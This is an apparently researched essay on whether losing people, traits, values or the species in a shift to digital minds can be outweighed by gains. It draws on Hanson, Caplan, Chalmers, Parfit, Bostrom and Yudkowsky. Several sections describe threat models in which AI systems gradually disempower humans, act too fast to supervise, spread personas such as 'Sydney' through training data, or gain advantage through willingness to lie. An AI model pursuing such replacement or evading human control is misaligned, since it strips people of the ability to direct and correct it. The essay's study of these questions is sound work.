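# Refusing or weighing the loss of parts of humanity in a transition to digital minds

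## The two stances, and what counts as a part of humanity

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a human brain or built as artificial intelligence. If such minds become numerous and powerful, parts of humanity may disappear, perhaps including particular people, a way of feeling, an art, or the biological species itself. There are two broad stances on this. On the no-loss view, the loss of a part of humanity is unacceptable whatever the gains. On the weighing view, such a loss counts against a change, but large enough gains can outweigh it.

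The economists Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson argued about this publicly in June 2016. Hanson had just published a book forecasting an economy in which copies of human brains, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. On the website Econlib (2016), Caplan asked him to rate three things on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the world of the book, and that world if humans go extinct within a year. The one-year span echoes a calculation in Caplan's Econlib review of the book. He reasoned that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance per em generation that they seize human property would add up to about 40% within the year.

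Hanson objected that he wrote as an expert on facts and that his values were irrelevant to the book. He then answered the questions, which he took to be about the value of the entire future. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches ems and so has a decent chance of going further. He lowered the 5 to 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year after ems arrive.

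Caplan was appalled, and replied on Econlib that he had no fear of robots wiping out mankind. But if they did, he wrote, it would be the worst thing ever to happen, and "an infinite population of ems would not mitigate this unparalleled disaster". Hanson objected in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is.

By Hanson's figures, the loss from the end of biological humanity (0.1) is a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the ems (3). Caplan's phrase, that infinitely many ems would not even mitigate the disaster, implies that ems count for nothing, not just that the loss is bigger than the gain. He might think so because ems may feel nothing. He had written in an Econlib post the same month that neglecting biological humans "makes sense if ems are literally conscious. Otherwise, not." That August, again on Econlib,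 he argued that if AIs only mimic thought and feeling, preferring trillions of them and no humans to the present world could be the greatest moral mistake ever made.

Someone who weighs the loss could agree entirely with that last claim, since minds without experience have no welfare to weigh. Caplan's verdict therefore combines a doubt about machine consciousness with a refusal to trade. Hanson addressed only the doubt, answering that such horror makes sense only to someone who thinks moral worth depends on what atoms a creature is made of. But a person can grant that ems are conscious and matter as much as anyone, and still deny that their happiness makes up for the loss of humankind, much as a birth in a family does not make up for a death. People who hold the two stances start to disagree once they both suppose that the digital minds feel.

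### Emulations and successors

Two kinds of digital mind would carry over very different amounts of humanity. A brain emulation, or em, is modelled on a particular person's brain. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes scanning the brain to record how it is wired, then running a working model with the same wiring on a fast computer. If the technique works, the em has that person's childhood memories and sense of humour. An AI successor is an artificial mind that was never human and would replace humanity as the main shaper of the future.

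Some people welcome that second prospect. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", with staff of several leading AI companies in the audience. Hanson has moved partway toward this view. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he counts AIs in general, not only ems, among humanity's descendants.

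Neither kind of mind is certain to exist. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected AI systems produced by machine learning to arrive first. That order matters because the minds that inherit least from humans would come first. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already took digital minds seriously.

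### Five things that could go missing

"A part of humanity" can mean individual people, human traits and capacities, dispositions to care about things, the things people care about, or the species or line of descent. A future can keep some of these and lose the rest, so a person who refuses to lose any part of humanity has not made clear which losses they refuse.

Individual people are the easiest of the five parts to identify, but whether they survive being scanned and uploaded depends on what a person is. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* sets out two theories. According to animalism, each of us is a living organism, and an organism does not survive conversion into software. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind that persists through such things as memory, plans and character. An em could then be the same person as before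 if functionalism is also true, meaning that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in neurons or in silicon. If a whole city uploaded itself and discarded its bodies, an animalist would conclude that everyone had died, while someone who accepts both functionalism and the psychological approach might conclude that no one had.

Traits and capacities can vanish while every person stays alive. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that destroys people's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* survives, but no longer creates art or music, uses complex language or makes discoveries. She suspects that many people would say humanity had ended in this case, and concludes that they value more than the existence of human bodies. She also borrows a subtler case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which humans live on as separate generations, each starting from scratch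 and unaware that any other ever existed. Each generation is as clever as people are now, but has lost its connection with the people before and after it.

A disposition to care is a tendency to want, enjoy, mourn or protect something. Hanson and Caplan disagree about how much these tendencies have already changed. Hanson writes in his book that people's descendants will probably differ from them in habits and attitudes as much as they differ from their own ancestors. If he is right, people have been losing dispositions throughout history, mostly without consenting to it, and refusing to lose any more would be a new policy. Caplan sees a largely constant human nature, and finds Shakespeare's characters more credible than those of modern fiction. If his view is correct, a technology that edits minds would threaten something that has so far changed little.

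Most of what people care about, such as languages, friendships, cathedrals and unfinished science, lies outside their heads. It is easy to confuse losing one of these things with losing the disposition to care about it. For example, if a disaster destroyed every score, recording and instrument, people who still loved music would grieve, but some of them would be humming within a day. A digital society might instead keep every piece of music ever recorded, but if its members had edited out their tendency to be moved by music, nobody would ask to hear any of it.

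The loss in the society without listeners is more worrying in one respect, because no one there complains about it. Someone who measures losses by the frustrated wishes of people alive at the time would find no loss there, but a great one in the world without recordings. People in the world without recordings can also repair their loss, since those who love music will make more. Finneron-Burns's virus causes a different loss, because it removes the capacity to compose but might leave a fondness for tunes intact.

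The last candidate for a part of humanity is the species, or more loosely the line of descent. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), distinguishes three kinds of extinction. In terminal extinction, *Homo sapiens* dies out permanently. In final extinction, it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, there are successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that matters. If *Homo sapiens* died out and AI successors took its place, the extinction would be terminal but not final. It would also be normative if the successors lacked such an attribute or capacity.

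Writers differ widely on who counts as humanity's descendants. Caplan takes "my descendants" to mean biological humans, while Hanson takes it to mean ems. Sauchelli notes that Toby Ord wants the word "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. The comparison is apt, but it leaves open whether a forest replanted with a different kind of tree is still the same forest, which is the question that divides Caplan from Hanson. She would keep human bodies in the definition of humanity because it may matter to people that those who achieve things have human bodies. Sauchelli is unpersuaded and asks why bodily kinship should weigh so heavily in practical choices.

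Nobody can hold the no-loss view about all five at once, because people die every day, and tastes and languages die with them. Anyone who wants to live by the view has to choose which parts it protects, and perhaps at what scale. For example, it might allow the loss of one person's habits but not of the human capacity for friendship.

### How strong a refusal

People who say that such a loss is unacceptable may have any of three claims in mind.

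One stance is a rule about conduct that forbids some acts even if they would make the world better. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that humans are the only creatures known to be able to take moral responsibility for what they do, and concluded that people must never act in ways that destroy the future possibility of such life. A rule like this constrains what people do, so it has little bearing on losses that no one inflicts. Other theories of right conduct are more permissive. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, infers that extinction would not be wrong if it had no unwelcome effects on the interests of people now alive, so a theory of this kind can forbid killing everyone but allow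 humanity to die out in a way that harms no one alive.

The refusal can also be a judgement about outcomes, that a world which has lost the part is worse, all things considered, than one that has kept it, whether the loss came through violence, slow drift or free choice. This is harder to defend, because it requires that no amount of cured disease or added happiness could make up for the loss. Some people do think this way about certain goods. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a group for whom the mere sum of happiness has little value, and the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress matter most. For them, a contented future without art, however large, would not be worth the loss.

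A third claim is that certain losses would leave almost nothing of worth behind. The fragility of value is one example, the claim that dropping a single human value from what guides the future could leave that future almost worthless. In practice this leads to an equally firm refusal, but one that is compatible with weighing, since the supposed gains would be worth next to nothing. If the gains turned out to be real and vast, someone who refused only because of fragility should change their mind, whereas someone who holds either of the other two claims, that the act is forbidden or that the outcome is worse regardless, would have no reason to.

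The two stances differ in how they answer when the loss stays fixed and the gain grows without limit. If the answer changes at some point, the view is a weighing view. A person who weighs can still regret every loss on the list, and Hanson himself called a drop of 0.1 a huge harm. A patient who agrees to an amputation to save her life may mourn the leg for years and still be sure that she chose correctly. Weighing can also lead someone to reject a trade. If Hanson had put the future without biological humans at 1.5, he would still have been weighing, but he would have turned the ems down. An argument from the research group Forethought for handing the future over to AIs has the same structure: since the future is likely to fall well short of ideal anyway, a handover only needs to be better than the alternative. A view can also be strongly reluctant without refusing, such as G. A. Cohen's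 conservative bias, a preference for keeping an existing valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it.

### Kinds of value, and whose it is

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about. A violin has instrumental value because it makes music, and the joy of hearing it may have intrinsic value. This distinction prevents some disagreements. If the only point of mental arithmetic is to get sums right, then a mind that uses a calculator instead has lost nothing of value, and losing the skill is acceptable under both stances. The hard cases are parts of humanity that are good for their own sake, or whose value people cannot agree on.

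Expected value is the average of what each possible result is worth, weighted by its probability. An even chance of saving ten lives or none, for example, has an expected value of five lives. Suppose a cautious policy is sure to keep biological humans alive but reaches the ems only with probability *p*. On Hanson's numbers, it is worth 5 if it reaches them and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. A reckless policy that is sure to reach the ems and to end biological humanity is worth 4.9, which is higher whenever *p* is below about 97%. Hanson didn't propose this trade, and he may not have meant his numbers to be used in calculations. But anyone who weighs by expected value and accepts figures like his should give up biological humanity to avoid a one-in-twenty risk of never reaching the ems.

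According to the total view, an outcome with more total wellbeing is better, no matter whose wellbeing it is, so ten billion happy ems are better than eight billion equally happy humans. Torres reports estimates that the galaxy could hold 10^45 digital people per century. The eight billion humans now alive are less than one part in 10^35 of that, which helps explain how a person could sincerely regret their extinction and still deduct only a tenth of a point.

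On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Killing one man and creating two happy ems is therefore simply a harm, because the ems would have missed nothing if they had never existed.

People who hold the total view don't always favour giving humanity up, and people who hold a person-affecting view don't always favour keeping it. If humanity dwindled away by choice, with no digital minds to follow, the first group would object and the second may accept it. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who held the total view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", since it would empty the future. Jan Narveson, who holds a person-affecting view, finds nothing bad in the same refusal if everyone makes it freely.

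## How becoming digital could cost something human

People could lose parts of humanity through failed copying, changed circumstances, competition, deliberate editing of minds, or a slow loss of influence over society. These causes threaten different things, and people have more control over some than over others. For example, a failed copy harms only those who upload, but humans could lose their influence even if nobody uploads and no machine feels anything.

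### A copy that feels nothing

The hope of moving a mind onto a computer rests on substrate independence, the thesis that mental states depend on how a system is organised and what it computes, not on its material. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively accept the thesis and hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They claim only that some AIs with designs quite unlike a brain's could be conscious.

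The best-known argument for the thesis comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in a woman's brain with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The rest of her brain is unaffected, so she behaves as before. They replace a second neuron, then a third, until the whole brain is silicon. If she now feels nothing, her experience must have either vanished at a single step or faded along the way. If it vanished, one neuron among tens of billions made the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, then halfway through she would have looked at a red apple and called it vivid while seeing something pale. She would have been badly wrong about her own experience even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that her experience survives.

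A companion argument addresses the worry that the silicon brain feels something different. If her experience of red became one of green somewhere in the series, the surgeons could pick two nearby stages that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain and switch her between them. The apple would change from red to green for her while she insisted that nothing had changed.

The weak point is that she would say all is well whether or not Chalmers is right, because each chip does what the neuron did. The argument therefore works only if a rational person couldn't be so wrong about her own experience. Someone who thinks that experience needs biology can answer that removing the biology is what would make her wrong. Massimo Pigliucci, who has debated uploading with Chalmers, compares consciousness to photosynthesis, because a computer model of a leaf produces no sugar. Defenders of substrate independence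 reply that a computer adding numbers really does add them, and that a mind is more like addition than like photosynthesis. Neither side has shown which comparison fits.

Work from 2025 leaves the question open. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, partly because a brain's activity can't be cleanly separated from its physical makeup, as software can from hardware. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2025) propose looking inside AI systems for features that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. Several of those theories assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness, so this method can't settle whether Seth is right. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey leaned towards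 thinking digital minds are possible, but weren't certain.

Chalmers's argument is also much less reassuring about AI successors than about ems. It covers only minds that surgeons could in principle reach from a human brain by small steps that each preserve how the brain works. An em fits that description, but an AI produced by machine learning probably doesn't. Even if Chalmers is right about the silicon brain, a civilisation of AI successors could still have no conscious experience.

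If Seth is right, better scanning wouldn't help, and everyone in a city that uploaded itself would lose their inner life. If substrate independence is true, the risk depends on how much of the way the brain works is captured by the scan. In either case, asking the ems whether they feel anything wouldn't settle the question. An accurate model of a woman who loved her children will say that it loves them whether or not it feels anything, so a society could lose all experience without anyone in it reporting a change.

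### A copy that is someone else

A copy might feel everything the original felt and still be a different person. In a commentary on the debate between Chalmers and Pigliucci, the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technologies, points out that two beings can both be conscious without any important connection between them. People want uploading to continue their own stream of experience.

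Chalmers (2014), in *Uploading*, gives one argument that a person wouldn't survive uploading and another that they would. The pessimistic argument starts with nondestructive uploading, which leaves the original brain intact. If a man walks out of the scanner and his upload wakes up in a computer, he is plainly still the original man, so the upload is someone else. Killing him afterwards wouldn't turn the upload into him, and destructive uploading seems to differ only in that the procedure itself kills him. The optimistic argument starts with gradual uploading. If surgeons replaced 1% of his brain with digital parts each month, he would seem to survive each month, and so to survive the whole process. It's hard to see why doing the same thing in an hour should kill him.

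Critics reverse the optimist's argument. If speed makes no difference, then slow replacement is equivalent to replacing the whole brain at once, which looks equivalent to making a copy and destroying the original. Anyone who thinks destructive scanning kills should then conclude that gradual replacement also kills, but more slowly. Another objection is that uploading treats a person like a novel, which exists wherever there is a copy of it, when a person seems more like one particular book on a shelf. Bostrom and Shulman take the optimistic side and compare waking up as an em to waking from a coma, but they present this as plausible and don't argue for it at length.

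Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about identity here. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both, since they are two people and he was one, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Strictly, then, he no longer exists. But if only one half had survived, most people would say he had lived, and it would be odd if the other half's survival made the result as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that normally link a person to their later self. A person can have this continuity with several successors at once.

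On Parfit's view, a person who wakes up as a thousand ems has what matters in survival a thousand times over. An animalist can accept this and still hold that everyone in the uploaded city has died, though their deaths were less bad than deaths usually are. Many people will find this hard to accept in practice. For example, a husband whose wife's em remembers their wedding in detail may still want to know whether the em is her.

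If scanning is voluntary, each person can choose whether to take this risk, and Nicholas Agar bases an argument against uploading on that choice. But people may come under pressure to upload. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that humans who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. Hanson told Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that the first scans would probably destroy the original brain, and that employers would soon want younger, more adaptable minds. He pictured companies asking the parents of very promising young children for permission to scan the children destructively.

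### Motives that lose their point

Even if the copying works and everyone agrees that ems are the people they remember being, their circumstances would be unlike any that human minds evolved in. Hanson expects ems to escape hunger, sickness and unexpected death, to spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, and to be able to afford a backup of themselves every five minutes of their own time. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would need a robot body about a millimetre tall for it to feel natural to control. Gravity seems weaker at that size, and wind stronger.

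Several human motives would then lose their purpose. Ems reproduce by copying adults, so sex no longer leads to children, and children become rare. Physical courage means less to someone who can restore herself from a backup. The meaning of death changes most. Hanson thinks that ems who make a copy for a short task and end it afterward will see the copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

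A motive can outlast its purpose, though. Contraception separated sex from childbearing long ago, and people still want sex. Hanson expects most of the demand for sex and romance to persist among ems, because an emulated brain has the desires of the brain it came from. For ems, the change in circumstances is close to unavoidable, since any mind that runs as software can in principle be copied and saved. But losing the motives themselves would require something more, such as selection or editing.

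Unlike humans who become digital, AI minds have never had a body or a childhood, and they have no inherited fear of death to outgrow. A system trained on human writing might describe that fear fluently without having felt it. Whether AI successors have anything like human motives depends on what their makers put in or what training happens to produce.

Humans think at roughly the same pace, which lets them follow the same events and feel part of one humanity. People could also lose this shared experience if they became digital and ran at different speeds. Hanson gave Fitch the example of an em (an emulated human mind) who speeds up to visit a faster culture and discovers a new kind of music. By the time the em's slower friends have tried it, the fast culture has moved on. A society could avoid this by running everyone at one speed, but it would give up one of the main advantages of being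 digital. AI minds running at different speeds could come to share less with each other for the same reason.

### Competition for copies

Whether ems keep motives that no longer serve a purpose depends partly on whether they earn more than they need to keep running, and in Hanson's economy few do. Instead of finding a thousand programmers, a company could find one who is unusually able and hardworking and copy her a thousand times. Suppose each copy costs $10 a day to run and earns $50. Each new copy would then bring in a profit of $40 a day, so people keep making more. The copies compete for work, and pay falls until it barely covers the cost of the hardware.

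A single gifted programmer could slow this down by limiting how many copies she allows, but not if others are nearly as good and more willing to be copied. Hanson estimates that with about 1,000 competing originals and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. He points out that most humans lived close to subsistence before the industrial era, as nearly all animals always have.

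The same process determines which minds exist. Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan, and expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, or about one original for every eight million people now alive. These ems would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. They would tend to be smart, conscientious, married and religious, and might work 12 hours of each subjective day. Most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies an em makes at the start of a workday, which retire or end by its close. Employers would pass over anyone who couldn't bear to end that way, so most ems would be people who don't mind.

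In Hanson's scenario, humankind would become less varied even though no one has to lose a trait. Someone who would rather paint than write software could live out her biological life as she is, perhaps in great comfort if she owns shares in the economy of emulated minds, or ems. But she would have few or no copies, so people like her would make up almost none of the next era's population. Hanson accepted this when he talked to Fitch, and said that a few hundred types of human would supply most of the work and would probably be less creative. He denied that the result would be inhuman, saying that humanity has many parts and the em economy would emphasise some of them over others.

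Hanson's main reply to people who find this future horrible is that to most ems, it seems good to be an em. He asks critics to look at the new era through the eyes of its typical residents before they reject it. Bostrom similarly warns in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that the question is how the worker feels, not whether a reader would be happy working constantly and never seeing loved ones again.

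The reply works against someone who pities the ems, but it is weaker evidence that their lives are good, because the economy selects for workers who approve of it. Bostrom and Shulman make the point more generally. If employers wanted compliance, an unusually compliant person could copy themselves into an enormous exploited underclass, and all the copies would consent. They therefore think people should try not to create minds that would probably be miserable, however glad those minds might be to exist. Hanson's ems might meet that standard, since they live in comfort and many of them like hard work, but their approval alone can't show that they do.

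The reply also doesn't answer someone who objects to what is missing. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* grants that, on utilitarian grounds, it is hard to fault a world whose people are really happy to work eighteen hours a day. He asks whether he may still defend his own values, which he admits are provincial and arbitrary, at any sacrifice. That comes close to the no-loss view, and the ems' happiness doesn't answer it.

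### When nobody is left to enjoy it

Hanson's ems keep human minds because he assumes that brains are too complex for anyone to reorganise usefully. Nick Bostrom did not assume this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which describes two ways in which competition could remove what people care about. In one, uploaded minds hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules that do those parts better, and minds that outsource more outcompete those that outsource less. Eventually, without anyone deciding to abolish experience, little is left except modules trading services with one another, and perhaps none of them is conscious.

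In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but have no time to play. Humour, dancing, art and idle conversation may have helped human ancestors to survive or find mates. If these activities don't help digital minds to support themselves, minds that only work will outcompete minds that spend time on them. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be global coordination to change which kinds of mind succeed.

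Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The firm replaces the workers with robots, then the inventor and the chief executive with algorithms, and each change raises profits. Next, banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. If this happens everywhere, the economy can keep building mines, factories and perhaps spaceships with no people left in it. Alexander, who takes the idea from the writer Nick Land, calls this the "Ascended Economy" and judges it "utterly pointless". He sees the em economy as an early stage of it, in which workers have lost some parts of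 their humanity and could lose the rest.

These scenarios are harder for Hanson to answer, because his defence of the em era relies on there being ems who enjoy it. They also apply to AI minds at least as much as to ems. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, whereas Caviola and Saad's experts expected machine learning to produce digital minds before brain simulation does. If the experts are right, the competitors will be minds that may never have had a sense of humour to lose. Competition would then remove human traits by making human beings unnecessary, without stripping anything from the machines.

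In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) separates the labour someone does from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He thinks that biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once AI is advanced enough, and that people should face this. But human values need not lose, because AIs could do the work on humanity's behalf.

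Carlsmith distinguishes two dangers to human values. The first is competition that all sides would rather avoid, such as an arms race. Both sides would gain from an agreement to stop, and he is optimistic that better technology will make many such agreements possible. The harder danger is that some values may have a built-in advantage. He imagines agents, which he calls "locusts", that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something, even for making paperclips, would hold back and might fall behind. No treaty could help, because the locust wants to burn the galaxy. Milder versions of this advantage are easier to imagine. An agent has more options if it is willing to lie or doesn't have to protect frail human bodies.

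Carlsmith isn't sure how bleak a world of locusts would be. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and any intelligent agent that models itself and the world may be conscious. If so, Bostrom's unconscious economy is less likely than it looks. Carlsmith is more doubtful that locusts would feel pleasure or be kind to the weak. On balance, he thinks the best futures would require limits on competition, though he fears the power to impose them could lead to totalitarian rule or stagnation.

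Competition is therefore likely to eliminate variety, play or consciousness only if it is intense and nobody restrains it. Hanson assumes these conditions, with competitive markets and little regulation. He says that strong global coordination could prevent the em economy but would need intrusive surveillance. A single em can't prevent the loss by refusing to give up music, because the only result would be fewer copies of that em. People would have to choose together, and enforcing their choice could take away freedoms that they also count as part of humanity.

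### Editing minds on purpose

Editing could create new kinds of minds to specification, while competition can only select from those that exist. Hanson allows for a limited set of tweaks. He suggests that many of the most productive ems might accept one with effects like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention and ems don't need it to reproduce.

Alexander thinks that Hanson greatly underrates what editing emulated brains could do. He notes that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, and that researchers could test stronger changes on thousands of copies and reload any that were harmed. He worries most about attention and reward. Stimulants already sharpen concentration, but they damage the body and can be addictive. An employer could apply the same effect only to the parts of an emulated brain where it was useful,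 so that a worker's mind could not wander. An employer who directly controlled the brain's reward centres could choose when a worker felt bliss or nothing, and would have more power than a slave owner. The worker might never want to think about anything but the task.

How much an em loses by turning off a trait depends greatly on who controls the change. An em who turns off her own sexual desire for a busy month, and can turn it back on, has lost very little. Her backups also preserve the version of her that had it. But the edited self decides whether to restore the trait, and if the edit also removed her wish to have it back, she will leave the backup in storage. When an employer controls the change, the decision to restore the trait belongs to someone who may profit from its absence.

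Editing would in some cases be the most voluntary of these losses, as when people remove chronic pain for their own sake. But the choice is free only if those who decline can still earn a living. When workers who accept an edit will do the same job for less, those who refuse can't find work, and the edit spreads through the population much as if it were compulsory. At wages as low as those Hanson describes, workers would have very little room to refuse.

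For AI minds, designers make the corresponding choice. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AIs to have specific motivations is not generally wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be. An AI that has never been able to grieve has not lost that ability, but humanity may still lose it if such AIs replace people who could grieve.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Biological humans who never upload could also lose a great deal, even to AIs with no inner life. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of their civilisation through ordinary improvements in AI, without any machine rebelling. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, and because these systems can't run without people. That dependence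 has kept them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody was steering. It is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society that could run without people.

Pay for labour has made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Firms pay people, who spend the money on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose to firms that don't, and people lose the wages that gave firms a reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need for educated and willing citizens, and so less reason to listen to them. The companies that gain can also spend their new wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow the change.

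The argument about culture bears most directly on what would become of humanity. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. Once AIs can create ideas, pass them on and choose between them, a creed could do people far more harm and still spread. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and it became easy to elicit the same personality from other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce.

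In one of the milder outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich and human art flourishes, but neither has much effect on where the world is going. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and reach wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. A person who wants only to preserve human traits and works might accept such a future, but someone who also values people's ability to direct their own history would lose something important. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a severe outcome, in which AIs outbid humans for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, and most culture happens between machines.

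Ems could also push biological humans aside, and Hanson expects them to. But ems would carry human culture, with tastes that came from human brains, so a song would still spread only if it moved someone. For a person who counts ems as human, gradual disempowerment is mainly a danger from AI.

How likely this is depends on whether people who lose their jobs to AIs must also lose control. Carlsmith distinguishes the two, since people could stop working and still direct the AIs that work for them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last, because AIs would act too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. They also argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because a company's obedient AIs would still serve the company's interest in replacing people. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

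*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that several of them assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans gradually lose power. But people might resist while they still have the means to. If millions of voters lost their wages, they could demand limits on AI well before governments stopped needing them. Economic growth could hide this loss of power for a long time, however. If people shared in that growth through investments or a basic income, they could be getting richer while their votes and labour still counted, and so have little reason to use either to resist.

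## Whether losing one human value could ruin the future

Many of the changes described so far would remove one part of a mind and leave the rest. Competition might end play among ems who still love and think, and an employer might edit out a worker's wandering attention without touching her sense of humour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the loss of a single value can be enough to ruin the future. He held that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human morals reliably and in detail. This contradicts what seems a natural expectation, that a future which keeps nine-tenths of what people care about will be about nine-tenths as good.

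### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky thought that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, so the essay gives his conclusion and some examples more than a proof. The argument has four premises:

1. Human value has many dimensions, which do not reduce to one another.
2. Only human brains contain these values, and other intelligent minds will not arrive at them just by being intelligent.
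3. A powerful optimiser drops whatever it does not value.
4. For some of the dimensions, a future that lacks that one alone is nearly worthless, however well it does on the others.

An optimiser here is anything that searches a huge range of possible actions for the ones that best serve its goals. Yudkowsky's standard example is an imaginary machine that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips. It would eventually eliminate music without being hostile to it, because musicians and concert halls take up matter that could become paperclips.

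The claim that value has many dimensions has a good deal of support. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas are a major theme, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The open-ended list includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A hedonist would object that all of these matter only because they feel good, which means that value has one dimension and the first step of the argument is wrong.

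It is less obvious that other intelligent minds would fail to find these values on their own. Yudkowsky's main evidence that they would fail is boredom. Any intelligent agent has a reason to try new things, since it may find something better. But a diner who cares only about how good each meal is might try thirty restaurants, find the best dish in town and order it every night until she dies, because more exploring would not help her. Most people would tire of the dish and want a change, even if the next one was likely to be worse. Yudkowsky thinks evolution turned a useful strategy into a feeling that people now value for itself, and that most possible minds would explore only as much as was useful, like the diner.

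High intelligence would not by itself lead a machine to fix wrong goals, because the machine would judge any proposed fix by the goals it already has. A paperclip machine, for example, would see that caring about music leads to fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky expects the loss of a value to be permanent for the same reason, since nobody left would want it back.

This part of the argument counts more strongly against AI successors than against ems, which would at least start out with a human brain's capacity for boredom.

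### Three minds with one thing missing

Yudkowsky describes three minds that each have nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it finds a single, highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time, across as much of the universe as it can reach.

Digital minds would make it easy to repeat a single experience. An operator could restart an em from the same saved state every evening, and she would live the same perfect afternoon each time. Her capacity for boredom would not prevent the repetition, because she would never remember the earlier afternoons. Preventing it would take someone outside the loop who wanted a more varied future.

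Another mind Yudkowsky imagines knows which feelings people enjoy most, but not that those feelings are meant to be about something. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It has become its own experience machine, an imaginary device described by the philosopher Robert Nozick that can give a person any experience she likes.

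The last mind values everything that people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them, much as in Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't quite know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confused him.

Of the three minds, the unconscious discoverer is the most convincing example of a worthless future, since most people find it hard to see what good there could be where nobody feels anything. But such a mind may be impossible. The other two seem possible, but it is debatable whether they are worthless. A hedonist would highly value a universe full of repeated bliss. Even someone who finds the replayed afternoon a terrible waste may think it better than an empty universe, perhaps much better. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that these futures have almost no value, and he relies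 mostly on readers sharing his reaction to support it.

### How much he would let go

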